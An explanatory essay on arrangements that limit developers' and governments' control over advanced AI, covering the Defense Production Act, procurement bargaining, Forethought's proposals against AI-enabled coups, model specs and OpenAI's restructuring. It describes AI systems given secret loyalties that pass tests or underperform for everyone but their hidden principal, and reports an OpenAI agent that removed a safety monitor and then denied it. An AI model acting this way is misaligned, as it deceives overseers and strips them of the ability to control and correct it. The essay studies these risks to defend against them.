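# Institutional arrangements for limiting developer and government control over advanced AI

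## Who controls advanced AI and what can limit that control

Control over advanced AI is the power to decide what the most capable AI systems do, whom they serve and when they stop. The companies that train these systems ("developers"), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold most of that power today. Those three accounted for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces, according to a 2025 figure that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites. Governments have a different kind of power over these systems, because they buy them, pass laws about them and, in some circumstances, can order a company to supply them.

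Company founders, legislators, courts and researchers have built or proposed arrangements to limit developers' or governments' control over advanced AI. Some operate inside a company, such as a nonprofit's power to dismiss the board of the business it oversees. Others are contracts, statutes or draft treaties. Comparing them requires defining what there is to control and what counts as a limit, and explaining why one party would accept a limit from another.

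### What control consists of

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the weights of the leading openly downloadable models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

A developer that wants to keep control therefore keeps the file on machines it can supervise and sells access over the internet. It can then watch how customers use the model, revoke their access, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded. The new holder can retrain the copy for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer knowing. Barnett argues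 that once a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to anyone else that all the copies are gone.

Training determines how the model behaves, including what it refuses and whose instructions it follows when two people disagree. Outsiders see little of this process. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes an extreme case in which police and armed forces depend on one company's AI, and the company has trained that AI to obey its chief executive over the ordinary chain of command. If that disposition is hidden, it is a secret loyalty, meaning the system serves one person or group against its stated purpose. Regulators tend to act after training. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a mapping of AI rules which found that most attention falls on deployment and operation, after design choices have already had their effects.

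A developer's terms of use can include usage restrictions, which contractually forbid certain uses of its model, such as in autonomous weapons. The developer may also train the model to refuse those uses, but it can quickly remove a restriction from the contract without changing the model.

According to Barnett, a leading AI model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train but only a few to run. Most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers, and a handful of factories make virtually all the high-end ones. Whoever controls the large data centers can therefore stop the next model from being trained, but can do much less about an existing model that other people hold. Control over training also weakens over time, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year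 on the estimates Barnett collects.

A company that trains a model may rent its computers from another company, which gives the second company some control too. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists cloud services, data, distribution and the models themselves among the sources of a few firms' power. According to the paper, the problem is worst when people cannot understand a decision about them, negotiate its conditions, change provider or get a review. Competing products do little to help people who have no practical way to switch.

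### What a state can do

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments have asserted authority over the national security uses of every technology that seriously altered the power of states, whoever invented it, while leaving the underlying science alone. This pattern may well hold for AI, but the paper concedes that AI differs greatly from nuclear capability because model weights can spread around the world within hours. A government with authority over a company would therefore not necessarily control every copy of its models.

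Procurement is the gentlest way for a government to exert control, since a government is a large customer and can set conditions on what it buys. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all AI contracts of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) adopt an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows and leaves the developer no further veto. A government can also decline to buy or discourage others from buying. A supply chain risk designation, the formal US finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, can bar the product from those systems and from contractors' work on them. The restriction on contractors extends the designation's reach because developers often supply military users through contractors with security clearances.

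Regulation applies to a whole class of companies, and it is usually public and open to challenge in court. A legislature might require reports from anyone who trains a model above a compute threshold (a set amount of computation), or forbid such training. A state can avoid outside scrutiny of its own AI program by classifying it and putting the chips in military data centers, out of reach of foreign inspectors and most of its own legislators. Barnett notes that the possibility of secrecy causes trouble even when no secret program exists, because other states cannot confirm its absence. A secret program could still be discovered, since few researchers can advance the state of the art and people may notice if many of them disappear into government work.

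Compulsion is the harshest of the state's ordinary powers. In the United States the main statute is the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950. As the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains, its first title lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when national defense calls for it. What this means for an AI developer depends on the demand, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates the possibilities:

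- The government could ask for priority, which is the same model everyone else gets, only first in the queue. Agencies use this power regularly.
- It could ask for the same model without the developer's usage restrictions. The government would call this an existing product on new terms. The developer would call it a product that it sells to nobody, and the default regulations let companies refuse orders for items they do not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the statute arguably favors the government here.
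- It could order the developer to retrain the model without its safeguards. That looks much more like a new product, and it raises the unsettled question of whether the order would compel speech.

The nearest precedent for forcing a developer to retrain a model is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, though the FBI was relying on a weaker statute than the Defense Production Act. Courts have had little occasion to rule on how far that act reaches, because presidents have barely used its broadest power, allocating goods and services, since the Korean War. President Trump said in September 2026 that the act and other national security laws already let the government rein in AI. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) cites experts who warned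 that nobody has tested these laws on the most advanced models.

The last form of control is ownership. In June 2026, Trump said the government may take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Five percent of ordinary shares would bring a share of the profits but far too few votes to replace a board. Full nationalization would give the state control of the weights, the training, the terms of use and any computers the company owns, all at once.

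### Private power and state power

Developers free of state control answer to few people, but a state strong enough to restrain them may itself gain unchecked power.

A paper from Harvard's Ash Center (2024) objects that the decision to build AI which could transform a whole society now belongs to "a few people at very few companies", and that no board of directors can adequately represent everyone affected. Planned Obsolescence argues that this concentration of control could get much worse if AI begins to speed up AI research enormously. The leading companies have been within months of one another in ability, but a lead of the same few months could then become a vast gap. Everyone else, including the police and army, might have to rely on the leader's AI for protection against that same AI. Keeping several companies level would help, but it is hard to arrange, and a tighter race leaves each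 company less room for safety work.

Government control of advanced AI can also concentrate power dangerously. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in order to protect democracy. The case for racing assumes that the winning state gains a decisive military advantage over other states. But a government with that advantage would also have it over its own citizens, and a small group inside the government might use it to seize power outright. This concern is weaker if AI gives a state only a moderate advantage, because ordinary courts and elections would then have a better chance of limiting the government's power.

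In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a narrow corridor, in which a free society survives between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. They argue that advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, towards a "despotic Leviathan" with far better surveillance or an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its standing to private actors with better AI.

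Public debate tends to focus on the danger of either developer control or government control, rather than both. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, says that a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sees the same call for central management that greets every major technological revolution. Both have a point, and simply transferring control between companies and government replaces one danger with the other.

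One party can lose control without another gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* acknowledges that a government can strengthen its control at the people's expense. Voting is the check on this, since officials who pursue the wrong goals lose office. But several parties can also lose control together, for instance when many firms depend on the same few AI services and those services fail.

### Kinds of limit

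Most limits on a developer or a state are vetoes, rights to appoint or dismiss, duties to disclose information or share access, penalties, or a mixture of these. When judging a limit, it helps to ask who can invoke it, who can remove it, and whether anyone would notice a breach.

A veto lets its holder stop an act before it happens. Usage restrictions give the developer a veto, which it exercises by refusing service. A customer with enough leverage can remove these restrictions at the next negotiation, for example by securing an "any lawful use" term. The developer can check for breaches when the model runs on its own servers, but it may have little more than the customer's word when the model runs on the customer's closed network.

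The right to appoint or dismiss leaders lets its holders choose who makes decisions, rather than control particular decisions. Shareholders, a nonprofit or a trust may have this right over a company, as voters do over a government. Open defiance is easy to spot, because a director whom the company refuses to seat will say so. But whoever can amend the company's founding documents can often remove the right. Its holders also need to know that something is wrong before they can act, and they may have to rely on the executives they would dismiss for that information.

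The United States has already tried requiring disclosure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the information-gathering powers in the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their training, their models' safety tests and their model weights. Only the executive branch could invoke this duty, and a new president ended it by rescinding the order. Misleading reports are also harder to detect than missing ones and may go unnoticed for years, which is why there is interest in external audits, in which people not employed by the developer examine its models, records or safeguards.

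A duty to share access requires the holder of a powerful model to let government testers, other branches of government or paying customers use it. The duty is meant to prevent a company from keeping its best system for itself. The regulator or customer who is owed access can demand it, and whoever created the duty, by law or by contract, can revoke it. Withholding a better system is probably the hardest kind of breach to detect, since outsiders would first have to know that the system exists.

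Penalties apply only after a violation. Prosecutors or regulators have to pursue them, courts can block them, and legislatures can repeal them. How well they deter depends on the chance of detection. A $50 million fine that a regulator could impose only one time in ten deters about as much as a certain fine of $5 million. A penalty does not deter someone who expects the forbidden act to put them beyond the reach of courts.

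The question of removal matters most when the party under the limit can lift it alone. Others then need a credible commitment from that party, which is a promise they can rely on because breaking it would be impossible, harmful to the party that made it, or visible. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argues that thriving markets need a state that cannot simply confiscate wealth, and he traces how federalism helped to bind the state in England and the United States. A developer dealing with a government is in much the same position as a property owner dealing with the state, and the public is in that position with both the developer and the government.

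The Defense Production Act shows how much a legal limit depends on its wording. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so this limit takes effect without anyone invoking it. The expiry date was September 30, 2026 when the Congressional Research Service wrote in August, but it had moved to December by the time of Phillips's article in September. In April, a committee voted 41 to 0 for a House bill that would extend the powers by five years and restrict the priority power to declared emergencies. That could narrow the president's discretion, but the president declares two of the three kinds of emergency himself, and a member of his cabinet determines the third.

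### Bargaining over the terms

Developers and states often negotiate these limits, and the result depends heavily on each side's outside option, which is what it gets without an agreement. Suppose an agreement to supply an AI model is worth 100 in total. Without it, the developer could earn 60 from other customers, and the state could get 10 from a poorer substitute. The agreement therefore creates a surplus of 100 − 60 − 10 = 30. If they split the surplus equally, each gets 15 more than its outside option, so the developer ends up with 75 and the state with 25.

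Now suppose the state threatens an action, such as scaring off the developer's other customers, that would cut the developer's outside option to 20. The surplus grows to 70, and each side adds half of it to its outside option, so the developer gets 55 and the state 45. The state has gained 20 without carrying out the threat. In general, if the developer's outside option is *d* and the state's is *s*, the developer receives *d* + (100 − *d* − *s*)/2, or 50 + (*d* − *s*)/2. Each one-point drop in the developer's outside option therefore reduces what it receives by half a point.

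A threat can reduce the developer's share even when it is uncertain. If the developer gives the threat a 50% chance, its expected outside option is 40 and it settles for 65. A competitor's offer to the state can have the same effect. If the offer raises the state's outside option from 10 to 30, the developer gets 65 even without a threat.

In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic over its usage restrictions. In Rozenshtein's view, the threat only had to be credible enough to change the company's behavior, however a court might later rule. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat within days and turned to a supply chain risk designation and a government-wide ban.

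The arithmetic leaves out principle and reputation. A party may refuse on principle to trade away some terms. If a developer thinks a certain use of its model is wrong, a worse outside option means it loses more by refusing, but doesn't make the use more acceptable to it. Reputation matters because the parties will bargain again, both with each other and with others who saw what happened. A developer that gives in to a threat shows its next customer that threats work, and a state that punishes one supplier gives other suppliers reason to doubt its contracts.

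The example also assumes that both sides know all the numbers. In practice, each side has reason to exaggerate how good its alternatives are, so they can miss a deal that would have left both better off. Another difficulty is that a party can't hold 55% of the right to forbid a use, as it can hold 55% of a sum of money. The parties can look for something divisible to trade instead, perhaps a shorter list of forbidden uses or a time limit. If they find nothing, either one side gets the disputed term in full or there is no agreement.

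## Proposals to stop a small group from using AI to seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report published by the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to overthrow a government, including in an established democracy. They therefore question an assumption behind bargaining over limits, that neither side can simply take control. They worry most about heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

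The April 2025 paper "AI-Enabled Coups" concerns AI systems that would outperform top human experts at weapons design, hacking, political strategy and persuasion, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers. Nobody had such systems at the time, but the paper says they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. It calls for safeguards before then, since the relevant abilities might appear quickly and at about the same time.

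### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers who follow orders, officials who carry out policies and workers who keep the economy running. If enough of them refuse, the ruler's plan fails. Coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Still, according to Forethought, a few battalions have been enough to seize power in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening.

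If AI could do the jobs of soldiers, officials and other workers, they would lose their power to stop a takeover by refusing to cooperate. Autonomous weapons could follow an order that human troops would reject, and AI could run the ministries after officials resigned in protest. Strikes would achieve little. The new ruler could later replace even the allies who had helped with the takeover. One estimate is that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of AI workers around the clock, if each ran as efficiently as a human brain.

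Armed forces will probably be cautious about giving AI control of weapons. But a war or a rival's progress could push them to deploy it before they have decided whose orders it should obey.

Hadshar has since emphasized a slower route to seizing power. She told podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that elections might continue while a small group made the important decisions. If a government drew its revenue from the AI industry, it would no longer need its citizens' taxes or labor, and citizens would lose much of their leverage over it. Safeguards against coups would then give only partial protection.

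### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. This could come about without anyone planning a coup, because leaders have legitimate authority and ordinary reasons to want obedient systems. A president who commands the armed forces, for example, can reasonably ask that military AI follow presidential orders. If the supplier trains the AI to obey both the president and the law without clear guidance on which comes first, the AI may carry out some illegal orders. A company could make a similar mistake by removing ethical constraints from the AI systems that do its engineering because the constraints slow the work down.

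Secret loyalties are another risk factor. In 2025, planting one in a major model would have been very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably have noticed. If AI takes over the research, an executive may not need those colleagues. Compromised systems could also pass the loyalty on to the models they help build, including models the company later sells to the armed forces.

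The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Rising costs may leave only a few developers able to compete, and a government might merge them into one. Access can also narrow within a company. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. A chief executive could demand an unrestricted version, citing productivity, and a head of state could do the same, citing national security.

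Each of these dangers can lead to the other. Someone with the best research AI could give an AI system a secret loyalty that other people's tools can't detect. A secretly loyal system could also perform badly for everyone except the person it serves, giving that person exclusive access to its full abilities without anyone else knowing.

### What developers could do

Forethought wants developers to write rules against assisting a coup into their government contracts and their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave and that developers train it to follow. For AI that works on AI research, the main rule would be to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty or get around the company's security. Refusing to help get around security also protects against exclusive access, because a plotter might otherwise obtain a model without safeguards.

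However, safety researchers do some of the same things as plotters. A team studying how to detect hidden loyalties may have to build models that have them, and an AI system can't easily tell that team from a group of plotters. One proposal is to allow such work by default, log it, and later compare the logs with each person's official duties. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need approval from more people, because they are more likely to produce a loyalty that nobody else can detect.

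To check compliance, several independent groups would try to get the model to break its rules. A designated team would then test the whole company by trying to obtain an unrestricted model or insert a secret loyalty. Security has to hold against the most senior executives, who can normally overrule the people in charge of it. To guard against them, the company could divide development among teams so that no one controls every stage. It could also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that people could detect later tampering with the weights.

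A model with a secret loyalty may still behave well in tests, because someone may have trained it to. Forethought's proposed alignment audits would search the model and its development process for hidden objectives. Auditors would need access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and its change history. Developers would arrange these audits, and governments could require them. Forethought prefers independent auditors but would accept an internal team with more access and an external team with less if a company refuses to give outsiders full access. The company's own team would then be the only check on whatever outsiders couldn't see.

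Auditors also need to start early, with the models that a developer uses internally. A military might examine a system thoroughly before buying it, but the AI that helped build the system could already have been secretly loyal and worked to get it through the examination. It is worth asking whether the outside audits that companies accepted under the White House Accord of September 2026 start that early.

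Sharing capabilities is the most direct remedy for exclusive access. Making everything public would be the simplest way to do it, but some capabilities are dangerous in themselves, so the authors would have developers treat them differently:

- Military research would stay with a small number of people, and several government bodies would oversee it.
- Hacking ability would go first to those who secure critical systems, especially in AI companies and the military, and more widely after they had strengthened their defenses.
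- AI research ability would go to employees on several teams and to auditors, so that nobody could create a loyalty too sophisticated for others to find.
- Strategic and general office skills would usually go to the public. If that proved too risky, the developer would still share them with its employees and board, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.

Equal access would be hard to verify, because two parties can have the same model while one has far more computers to run it on. Developers would therefore have to report who uses their models, for what purpose and with how much computing power, and independent auditors would check the reports.

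### What governments could do

Principles for government use mainly address the danger of openly loyal AI. Forethought proposes that government AI should not serve partisan interests and that no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. An army could keep its existing chain of command and put each officer in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons. A general who wanted to use them all would still have to persuade the officers under them. Alternatively, the army could require several people to approve any order for a large group of weapons to act together, and perhaps let a court veto it.

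One tentative proposal is to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. The human army would then be solely responsible for dealing with an uprising, so soldiers would still have the chance to refuse. Before a military deployed any such system, many independent parties would test it in a wide range of scenarios. The weapons would also need a remote off switch that works even if the AI behaves unexpectedly.

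Governments and developers could also write these principles into their contracts. Forethought thinks the principles would then be hard to remove, because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's demand in 2026 for an "any lawful use" term suggests that this protection is weaker than Forethought hoped, since a government can refuse to sign a contract it dislikes and can threaten the supplier.

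Oversight of AI projects addresses both exclusive access and secret loyalties. Legislatures and executive agencies would need their own technical staff, and regulators might require approval before a developer took certain dangerous steps. Developers would report what their models can do, including models they use only internally, to officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies. Most politicians couldn't judge these reports, so they would rely on auditors with deep access to confirm them. If a company misled the auditors, legally protected whistleblowers could still report it. AI systems could also be set up to alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup.

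Overseers need capable AI as well as good information. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar argued that legislatures, courts and investigative journalists should have access to the most advanced models, because otherwise only the executive branch would have it. Outside checks would be much harder if a government merged the leading developers into one project, because nobody outside it would have comparable expertise.

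Buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers limits the harm from an undetected secret loyalty. Suppose an army has 900 autonomous vehicles, 300 from each of three suppliers. A secret loyalty in one supplier's AI would turn 300 vehicles against the government and leave it with 600. But if all three suppliers had used the same developer's AI to design their vehicles, one compromised model could turn all 900, so the army has to check which AI each supplier used. Even with independent suppliers, 300 vehicles could be enough for a coup if the other 600 failed to respond.

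### Rules trained into the model

If AI replaces soldiers and officials who could have refused to help seize power, models that refuse could restore some of the lost protection. The simplest rule for such a model is to obey the law. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "law-following AI" for AI agents designed to refuse illegal actions even when the person they work for orders them. Forethought recommends a similar rule as a protection against every kind of AI-enabled coup. The rule is attractive because legislatures and courts, rather than the developer, decide what counts as misuse.

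Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to consider whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, not only whether it is legal. The company wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed, and to refuse to help "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by fair methods, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic's examples of illegitimate conduct include coups, ignoring court rulings and inserting hidden loyalties into AI systems. The constitution absolutely forbids Claude to assist the most severe and flagrant attempts, and leaves most other cases to Claude's judgment.

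The clause about Anthropic itself matters because the company otherwise has a privileged position. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany notes that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over users' and credits the company with disclosing this awkward fact.

Under Anthropic's rule, Claude should refuse to help with a power grab, but it should not undermine appropriate human oversight, even to prevent a worse harm. If the company's leaders asked for such help and Claude declined, they could try to train a replacement that would comply. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* notes that it is extremely unclear what Claude should do when the people in command of it are illegitimate, such as thieves who have stolen its weights.

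OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets red lines, including a promise that the company will not allow people to use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". Another red line is that humanity should control how people use AI and how developers shape its behavior. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 but left the red lines unchanged, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

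The strictest rules in the Spec have "root" authority, which means that no user, business customer or message from OpenAI can override them. An OpenAI executive therefore shouldn't be able to lift a root rule by typing an instruction to the model. The company can still lift one by rewriting the Spec, which is the only source of root rules.

The companies differ in how much they want a model to rely on its own judgment. In the October text, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". OpenAI applies the same approach to its own instructions. The model should support people's efforts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and should flag evidence that someone has compromised that oversight. Anthropic asks Claude to use more judgment about who deserves power. This could help Claude recognize a takeover that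 stays within the law, but it also makes Claude's behavior harder to predict and gives Anthropic, which trains that judgment, more influence over Claude's conclusions.

OpenAI and Anthropic each write and revise the rules for their own models. Forethought observes that laws are harder to establish and to remove than company policies. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from root level to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he reports that Anthropic's Opus model assessed it as making no practical difference. He could spot the change because OpenAI publishes each version of its rules. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, he argues that it is too early for Anthropic to make its document hard to amend, but he also points out that the company doesn't address who is in charge of changes. The constitution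 covers Anthropic's mainline models, and some of its specialized models don't fully fit it.

Outsiders can read the published rules but have no reliable way to confirm that a model follows them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI admits that they don't yet fully do so. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that, a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent of its own got rid of a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* asks for more data on whether Anthropic's constitution has changed Claude's behavior.

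Anyone can ask a public model for help with a coup and count how often it refuses. But these tests don't cover a version the company keeps for itself, and they may miss a loyalty that appears only in conditions the testers haven't tried. Forethought wants developers to publish data on how well their models follow the rules. For military and research models, it also wants developers to show the full specs to several parties and release redacted versions to the public. Specs have no settled standard, and *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them.

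### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In 2026, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic initially limited access to its own staff and a small set of customers. Through Project Glasswing, it then gave access to selected organizations that run important digital infrastructure, including Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase. They could use the model defensively, which gave them time to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers had a comparable model.

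This is close to what Forethought recommends for hacking ability. It also matters for preventing coups, because a group with far better hacking tools than anyone else might seize or disable a military's autonomous weapons. Defenders can limit what such a group can do by fixing vulnerabilities in advance, but protecting banks and cloud services doesn't by itself protect weapons.

The same restriction gave Anthropic a great deal of power. It decided, without agreed public criteria, which organizations were important enough to protect early and which it could trust with the model. Governments and companies outside the program had to depend on its choices. The advantage from any one model is likely to be temporary, since competitors tend to catch up, but a developer faces the same decision again with each major advance.

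Releasing Mythos to everyone would have ended the exclusive access, but it would also have armed criminals and hostile states. Forethought responds that several trusted parties could have a dangerous capability and monitor one another's use of it, which would keep it from most criminals without leaving it to one company. Even locking a model away from everyone is risky if the safeguards are weak, because the first person to get around them would have sole access. Under these proposals, auditors, government safety institutes and legislators would have access alongside the infrastructure companies, and more than one organization would review the usage logs. Someone would still have to choose the trusted parties, and a government that made the choice could favor its allies just as a company could.

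### Objections and replies

A leader might take power without giving any clearly illegal order. The legislature could pass emergency powers, or AI could help officials find loopholes and write legal arguments good enough to persuade the military's own AI systems. Forethought accepts that it isn't clear what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about the law. It proposes separately prohibiting some dangerous acts that may be legal, such as building secret loyalties into AI systems, and testing models on many borderline cases. Requiring several officials to approve an order may be more dependable, because any one of them can refuse before the legal question is settled. Anthropic also anticipates that laws could change for the worse, and says that Claude's support for checks on power need not depend on the law requiring them.

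Audits may miss a secret loyalty, even if detecting one is no harder in principle than creating one, because the auditors might have weaker AI than the developer or too little access. Forethought proposes giving auditors the developer's strongest research AI and the latest work on detection, and using tight security to make loyalties harder to insert. These measures work best when several developers have similar abilities. If one is far ahead, only its own systems may be good enough to do the audit, and those systems could be secretly loyal too.

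Hadshar considers such audits helpful but narrow, and in Qureshi's account of her views, they could backfire by shifting the chance of seizing power from one actor to another. For example, an audit might stop a chief executive from secretly making an AI system loyal to them but do nothing about a president who openly demands its loyalty.

The most obvious objection is that a powerful leader could remove the safeguards before attempting a coup. Forethought agrees that the risk is real but thinks other powerful people would resist losing their access to information or their say in decisions. A leader would also have less of an excuse to remove safeguards that barely reduce productivity. Forethought adds that many people who might seize power would do so only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards could prevent a large share of attempts. This is probably its best reply,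 since it doesn't depend on stopping someone who is determined.

They also hope that leaders will agree to limits while none of them knows who will be in a position to take over, since each would then have reason to fear a coup by someone else. A company or government that pulls clearly ahead has less reason to fear this, so such an agreement would be easier to reach while the leading developers are still close together.

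## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI's founders tried to decide who would control the most capable AI before anyone had built it. In 2015 they set up OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody could buy OpenAI, and its directors owed their duties to the mission rather than to investors.

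The work soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary and reserved the right to govern AGI once it existed. So if AGI turned out to be enormously profitable, the nonprofit would receive most of the money and decide how people could use the technology.

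### The board dismisses Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board did not need investors' approval, and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, had almost no warning. More than 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Some investors considered suing. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

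The directors lost because an AI company is worth very little without its researchers, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. No court or shareholder overruled the board. Forethought fears that AI will remove the power of staff to refuse to cooperate. OpenAI's staff still had that power, and they used it to undo a decision by the board, whose job was to hold the chief executive to account. If AI did most of the research, a future board could withstand a threat by staff to leave, provided that the AI followed the board's instructions over the chief executive's.

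### Why OpenAI needed the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit would become a separate charity working on health care, education and science, with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

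But a charity can't dispose of its assets as freely as an ordinary owner can. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in that state, wherever they are incorporated. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan first came out. She hired her own lawyers and financial adviser to examine the plan and coordinated with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

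Neither attorney general had to win a lawsuit to have leverage, because a long delay would have been expensive for OpenAI. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a news article on the final deal, the company stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it had not converted by the end of 2025. Refusing a deal was therefore a poor option for OpenAI and got worse as the deadline approached, while the attorneys general lost very little by waiting. A state has no comparable leverage over a developer that has never been a charity, such as Anthropic.

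OpenAI also had bargaining power, because California Attorney General Bonta presumably did not want the state to lose the jobs and money that OpenAI brings. His *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) begins with several paragraphs on these benefits, and its first term keeps the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company in California.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to remove the nonprofit from control. Both attorneys general agreed in October not to object to a revised version, in return for 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of advocates who had campaigned against the change, compares the result with what came before and with what OpenAI first wanted:

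| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Choice of directors and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | On safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No separate right |
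| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

The attorneys general preserved much of what the December plan would have removed, but not the profit caps or the general priority of the mission. The nonprofit's larger stake is hard to compare with its old one. If OpenAI earned only moderate profits, 26% would be far better than 2%, but if AGI produced extraordinary profits, the old right to everything above the caps might have been worth much more. OpenAI has not published enough about the caps for outsiders to work out which stake is worth more.

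### The Foundation's special shares

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or a material part of its assets, create new shares that carry votes on directors, or reduce the rights of Class N shares.

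Other shareholders have no say in appointing directors, but they can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation's ordinary shares make this difficult. If votes are proportional to ownership and the Foundation votes its 26% against a dismissal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. Microsoft, which held roughly 27% after the restructuring, could block a dismissal by siding with the Foundation.

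The Class N rights don't depend on the 26% stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell every ordinary share and still choose the board. She regards this as a risk that investors should know about before OpenAI goes public. Selling the shares would both help and hurt the mission, because the Foundation would no longer have a financial stake in the company's success but would lose the votes that help it protect a director whom investors dislike.

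For now, the Foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the deal, implying a company value of $500 billion. It also holds a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would value the company at around $5 trillion even without new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that these holdings give the Foundation a reason to favor speed when it should be cautious.

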